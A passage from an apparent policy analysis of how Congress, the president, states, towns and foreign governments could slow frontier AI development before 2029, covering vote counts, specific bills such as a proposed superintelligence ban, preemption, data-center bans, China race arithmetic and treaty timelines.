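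Money mattered less than allies in government. The side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 50 percent of the issues where researchers could compare the two sides. The side with more high-level officials behind it won on 78 percent. Groups seeking a change had about a 24 percent chance of succeeding within two years if the president's administration did not actively oppose them, and about a 6 percent chance if it did.

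Most of these issues got little public attention, so the 6 percent is only a loose guide to AI, and a disaster could quickly make it outdated. But the two-year period fits, because the Congress that takes office in January 2027 will have to deal with Trump for its entire term.

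## From an election result to a binding slowdown

To slow AI by federal law before January 2029, Congress would need either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but their majorities are too small to override a veto without Republican votes. States, towns and foreign governments can act without him, though most of their tools are weaker.

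### The votes in the new Congress

By November 24, Democrats had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and Republicans at least 173, with three races still open, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). A simple majority can pass a bill in the House, so Democrats need no Republican votes there. Democrats also won 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

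The Senate is harder because a minority of senators can filibuster most bills, which keeps them from reaching a vote unless 60 senators vote to stop it. *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) describes two ways around this. The first is budget reconciliation, which lets bills on spending and taxes pass with 51 votes. It might allow a tax on computing power but probably not a ban on training. The second is for the majority to vote to change the 60-vote rule. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on December 1, has not said whether he would support that change.

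After a veto, a bill becomes law only if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber pass it again. The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats agree.

| Goal | Senate votes | Republican senators needed | House votes | House Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill, president signs | 60 | 4 | 218 | 0 |
| Tax or spending bill, president signs | 51 | 0 | 218 | 0 |
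| Override of a veto | 67 | 11 | 290 | 28 to 31 |
| Treaty, president submits it | 67 | 11 | none | none |

Overriding a Trump veto would take the votes of about one in six House Republicans and one in four Republican senators. Ending the filibuster would help little before 2029. A bill with the 67 Senate votes needed for an override already has more than the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and if Trump wanted to sign a bill, the four Republican senators needed to reach 60 would probably vote for it.

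Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of regular vetoes. It overrode Trump once in his first term, on the annual defense bill, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Republicans were willing to defy him on a bill that pays soldiers, but they would have less reason to do so for a limit on AI companies.

### The federal bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote the most far-reaching bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would ban developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors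 call the "corporate death penalty".

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had rules in place. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system.

No other federal proposal would delay frontier systems as soon, but the length of the pause is uncertain. The pause would end once the department had written its rules, so the president who appointed the department's head would largely control how long it lasted. A president who opposed the pause could end it quickly with lenient rules. The Department of Homeland Security began operating about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but it mostly combined existing agencies. A department of AI would have to hire technical staff and write rules that no agency has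 written before.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The complaint is serious because the sponsors' definition uses "match or exceed", a much lower bar than far exceeding humans at nearly all mental work. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus objects instead that the ban would be permanent and cover only one country. He wants a federal AI agency and thinks a pause of even several years may be necessary.

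Casar has also proposed a narrower measure. Reason reported that in November he called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) outlines a similar bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Like the speed limits Amodei proposed, such a ban would directly restrict frontier systems. But lawmakers would have to decide how much AI help human researchers may use, since developers already use old models to build new ones.

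The bill that came closest to a vote in 2026 was much milder. On September 29 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). So the Senate never voted on the bill, and nobody knows how many senators would have supported it.

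Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its terms. A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security were in immediate danger.

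A 45-day review would delay each release by about six weeks at most, but the time between releases would stay the same. Developers could use the wait for testing they would have done anyway. The standards could matter more if the board used them to hold back models that failed. Even then, a company could keep using an unreleased model for its own research, where self-improvement would take place.

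Cruz said that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that federal standards must also deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He was working with the Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, on his own bill about catastrophic risks. Josh Hawley, another Republican, has proposed mandatory testing before release and legal liability for attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with much of his party. John Kennedy, also a Republican, has a "kill switch" bill for shutting AI systems down.

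Cruz, Thune, Hawley and Kennedy would give Democrats the four Republican votes they need to reach 60. But they support different bills, and none has proposed a pause. In mid-September, Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on any of the main bills (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold reported that bipartisan talks had stalled (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

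Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins. Democratic leaders will then control the schedule, but their first 100 days are already crowded. ABC News reported that they plan votes on health coverage and a long series of investigations into Trump. Tom Suozzi, a centrist Democrat from New York, wanted his party to spend 75 percent of its time on affordability and the rest on accountability. A bill to slow AI would need to fit one of those categories or respond to an emergency.

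### Attaching a limit to a bill that has to pass

Congress often adds controversial measures to bills it cannot easily reject, such as the annual defense bill or the laws that fund the government. Opponents then have to give up something they want to stop the measure, although the number of votes needed to pass it stays the same.

The law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the United States passed this way. The House approved a standalone version in March 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. In April, House leaders attached a revised version to military aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, and it became law within days.

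The law took effect on January 19, 2025, but Trump, who returned to office the next day, repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it while he arranged a sale. He could do the same with an AI limit that Congress had forced on him. Congress could reduce that risk by letting states or private citizens sue developers that violate the limit.

Provisions added to must-pass bills can also be removed. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A standoff over government funding might not work either. For 43 days that fall, Democrats refused to fund the government in order to save health insurance tax credits. They gave in without saving the credits and now plan to vote on them again. To try the same thing for AI, they would have to care about it at least as much as they did about the credits.

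The new Congress will probably finish its first annual defense bill in December 2027. It could plausibly include a limit on frontier training in that bill, since the rogue-agent attacks of 2026 were a cybersecurity matter. If another bill happens to have an earlier deadline, the limit could pass a few months sooner.

### What a president can order

A president can act much faster than Congress, but the next president can undo what they did just as quickly. President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on voluntary reviews before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Gold reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) that in October Democrats were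 still pressing the White House for answers about an AI framework it had kept secret.

The accord of September 29 was voluntary too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for four layers of control: a company's internal controls, internal reviews, outside reviews, and oversight by an independent board.

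None of the four layers limits how capable a model may be, and the accord sets no penalties. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that fell short, but Gold and Talcott (2026) noted in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that enforcement was an open question. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to sue a company that publicly promised audits and skipped them. Such a case would punish the company for deception but would not limit how fast it develops AI.

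The accord could still lead to legislation. According to Roll Call, it states that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ...". Amodei called the accord only "a start". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself and that Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. If Vance is the Republican nominee in 2028, he will probably have to defend that record.

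A president who wanted to slow AI could order a binding limit on the first day, perhaps under emergency or defense production laws. Developers would sue. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required agencies to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic importance, and no law clearly lets a president stop a company from training a model. A week after taking office in 2021, Biden ordered a pause on new oil and gas leases on federal land, where his authority was much stronger. A federal judge blocked the pause within five months. An order on AI would therefore be a poor substitute for a law, though it might give Congress a little time to pass one.

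### State laws, ballot initiatives and preemption

California and New York already regulate frontier developers, but only lightly. The California law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 makes large developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote, has similar requirements and takes effect in January 2027. The legislature first passed a stricter version that barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed that ban.

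Neither law delays a frontier system. Newsom's September 18 order to speed up independent oversight and kill switches could lead to something stronger, but his term ends in January and his successor can drop the order.

California could do far more, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. A law that capped training by any company doing business in the state would put all four under pressure at once. They could train in Texas, but moving thousands of researchers or giving up the largest state market would be harder. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028, and one passed by two-thirds of both chambers could take effect immediately.

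California voters could also pass such a law themselves. In 2018 they banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, including pigs raised in other states, and the Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2023. That ruling would give some legal protection to a ban on selling access to the most capable models. The ban would stop only sales in California, so a developer could still train the model and use it elsewhere. California normally puts initiatives on the ballot only in even-numbered years, so the earliest likely vote is November 7, 2028, and the law would take effect that December.

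Washington State is quicker because it votes on initiatives every November. A measure approved on November 2, 2027, would take effect 30 days later. Microsoft and Amazon are based there, but most of the leading model developers are not, so a Washington law would reach those developers mainly through sales and data centers. New York and Texas have no statewide initiatives. Supporters in any state would face an opposition campaign at least as well funded as the one that defeated food labels in California.

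Congress can cancel any of these laws through preemption. Trump cannot do so alone, but in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Once Democrats control both chambers, Republicans and the industry will have to offer something in exchange for a preemption law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's June proposal of "reverse federalism", which would turn recent and pending state laws into a national standard.

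Some versions of this trade would help slow AI. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The power to block a model is worth more than California's reporting rules. A weak federal standard would be a bad trade, because it would leave safeguards about where they are and stop states from going further. Supporters of a slowdown could ask for a law that sets a national minimum and lets states exceed it.

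### Whether local bans slow AI or move construction

A town's ban on data centers can take effect within weeks, sooner than anything Congress could pass. Its effect on AI depends on whether developers can build somewhere else. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and allowed only a limited number from 2022. Companies built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, which became one of the largest data center hubs in Southeast Asia within a few years.

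The delay depends on how much computing capacity local bans remove after developers have moved what they can. Suppose the computing power available for AI doubles every year. A net reduction of 5 percent would then delay the industry by about a month in reaching any given level, and a reduction of half would delay it by a year. The refusals of November 2026 covered parts of ten states and probably reduced national capacity by a net amount well below 5 percent.

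Even that may overstate the delay to frontier systems. A company short of computing power can keep its machines for training by raising prices or limiting customers' use. Developers also train their largest models at a few very large sites, most of which they have already built or started building.

Statewide moratoriums could have more effect, depending on the state. Maine has few data centers, so a moratorium there would probably do little. Texas and Virginia have more than almost any other state, so a long halt in either would force developers to change their plans. The moratorium that Gina Hinojosa wants in Texas is probably too short to do that. Even if several large states acted together, developers could build in Canada or the Persian Gulf.

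### China and the case against slowing alone

Opponents of a slowdown argue that China will take the lead if the United States slows. Cruz made this argument on the Senate floor when he described AI as an economic and ideological race. If Chinese developers reached the most capable systems first, a slowdown would have changed who controls those systems without preventing them from being built.

How soon that could happen depends on the size of the American lead and on how much each side slows. Let *L* be the lead in months, and let *u* and *c* be the speeds of American and Chinese progress compared with today's speed. China catches up after

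*L* / (*c* − *u*) months.

Suppose the United States leads China by eight months. If the United States pauses and China continues at full speed, China catches up in eight months. If the United States slows to half speed instead, China takes 16 months. Chinese developers would probably slow down too, because they learn from American models and depend partly on American-designed chips. If they slowed to three-quarters speed while American developers worked at half speed, they would need 32 months to catch up, which is longer than the next Congress will last.

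This arithmetic is a reason to prefer a moderate slowdown with strict export controls to a long ban by one country. Sanders and Casar recognize the problem, since their bill would make it American policy to use export controls and international agreements against superintelligence anywhere in the world. But export controls could backfire over time by encouraging China to make better chips of its own.

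Some supporters of a slowdown reply that a race to build something nobody can control has no winner. This argument persuades only people who think loss of control is likely. Someone who expects American companies to solve the control problem in time, and trusts Chinese companies less, would rather keep racing.

An agreement with China would answer the objection best. On the day the Sanders-Casar bill appeared, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Under the Constitution, only the president can make a treaty, and two-thirds of the senators present must approve it. The new Senate cannot start this process or force Trump to. If he did submit a treaty, 11 Republicans would probably vote for it, since a Republican president would be asking them to.

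Governments can conclude a treaty quickly once they want one. Negotiators for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain met in Moscow on July 15, 1963, to discuss a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19 in September, and it took effect on October 10. But the three countries had been discussing a ban for years, and each could detect the others' tests from far away. Satellites can find a large data center but cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To verify a slowdown, inspectors would have to look inside, or chips would need a built-in way to report their use.

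A president can also make an international agreement without a treaty. If Congress approves it as an ordinary law, it needs 60 votes in the Senate instead of 67. President Nixon won approval this way in 1972 for a five-year agreement with the Soviet Union that limited nuclear missiles. An agreement the president makes alone needs no vote in Congress, but the next president can abandon it, as Trump did with the Paris climate agreement.

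### What other democracies could do alone

The European Union already has more formal power over frontier models than the United States does. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue and to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market. These powers apply to what companies sell in Europe, so a developer could train a model in the United States and release it in Europe later or not at all.

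Losing the European market would reduce the income that pays for an AI company's next model, and the threat of losing it can change the company's behavior. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about a month, until the company changed how it handled personal data. But a cap on training would require a new European law, and the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to taking effect.

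Countries that supply the chip industry could slow AI everywhere, including in China. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the world's most advanced chip-printing machines, and factories in Taiwan use them to make most frontier AI chips. If the Netherlands stopped exporting the machines, existing factories would keep running, so the shortage would build up over a year or two. Stopping Taiwan's chip exports would have a much faster effect, but Taiwan relies on the United States for its defense and would be very unlikely to do this against American wishes. The Netherlands has limited its sales to China partly because of American pressure, and the United States would also press it not to stop all exports.

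Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and a British government with a majority can change the law in weeks. It could limit DeepMind's work there, but Google could move that work to California. Other democracies can therefore do more by joining an agreement that the United States supports than by acting without US support.

### A calendar for two paths

The first path depends on the Congress elected in 2026 and the current president. The dates are the earliest that seem realistic if there is no disaster.

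| Date | What has to happen | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2027 | Supporters agree on one bill, and committees approve it | Health care and investigations take up the time, or sponsors keep competing bills |
| July 2027 | The House and Senate pass the bill | Fewer than four Republican senators support it |
| September 2027 | Trump signs it, or Congress overrides his veto | Fewer than 11 Republican senators or about 30 House Republicans defy him |
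| December 2027 | If it failed in the fall, Congress adds it to the defense bill | Negotiators drop it or replace it with safety standards |
| January 2028 | A limit written into the law takes effect | Developers sue, or Trump does not enforce it |
| Late 2028 or after | Limits that an agency has to write take effect | The agency writes weak rules or misses its deadline |

The veto is a bigger obstacle on this path than time. A limit that took effect in January 2028 would come early enough to delay the systems expected around the end of that year. To meet that date, Congress would have to write the limit into the law itself, as a number or a clear prohibition, because federal agencies usually take a year or more to write a major rule. A serious accident could shorten the timetable to a few months and might be the only thing that changes Trump's mind.

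The second path waits for the next president.

| Date | What has to happen | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Supporters finish a draft law and get candidates to promise it | Candidates promise only oversight |
| January to June 2028 | A candidate who made the promise wins a nomination | Primary voters choose on other issues |
| November 7, 2028 | That candidate wins, with a friendly Congress | The economy or the other party's popularity decides the race |
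| January 20, 2029 | The new president orders a temporary limit | A court blocks it |
| February 2029 to March 2030 | Congress passes the law | It lacks 60 Senate votes, or other promises come first |
| 2030 | An agency's detailed rules take effect | The systems already exist |

The range for how long the law would take to pass comes from two earlier laws. President Clinton signed the Family and Medical Leave Act, which lets workers take unpaid leave for a birth or illness, 16 days after his inauguration in 1993. President Obama signed the Affordable Care Act 14 months after his. The health law was longer and more bitterly contested, but Clinton could sign so soon mainly because Congress had already passed the leave bill twice under President George H. W. Bush, who vetoed it both times.

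A veto in 2027 could therefore shorten the second path by a year. Congress would already have agreed on a text and voted on it publicly, so candidates in 2028 would have a specific bill to support or oppose.
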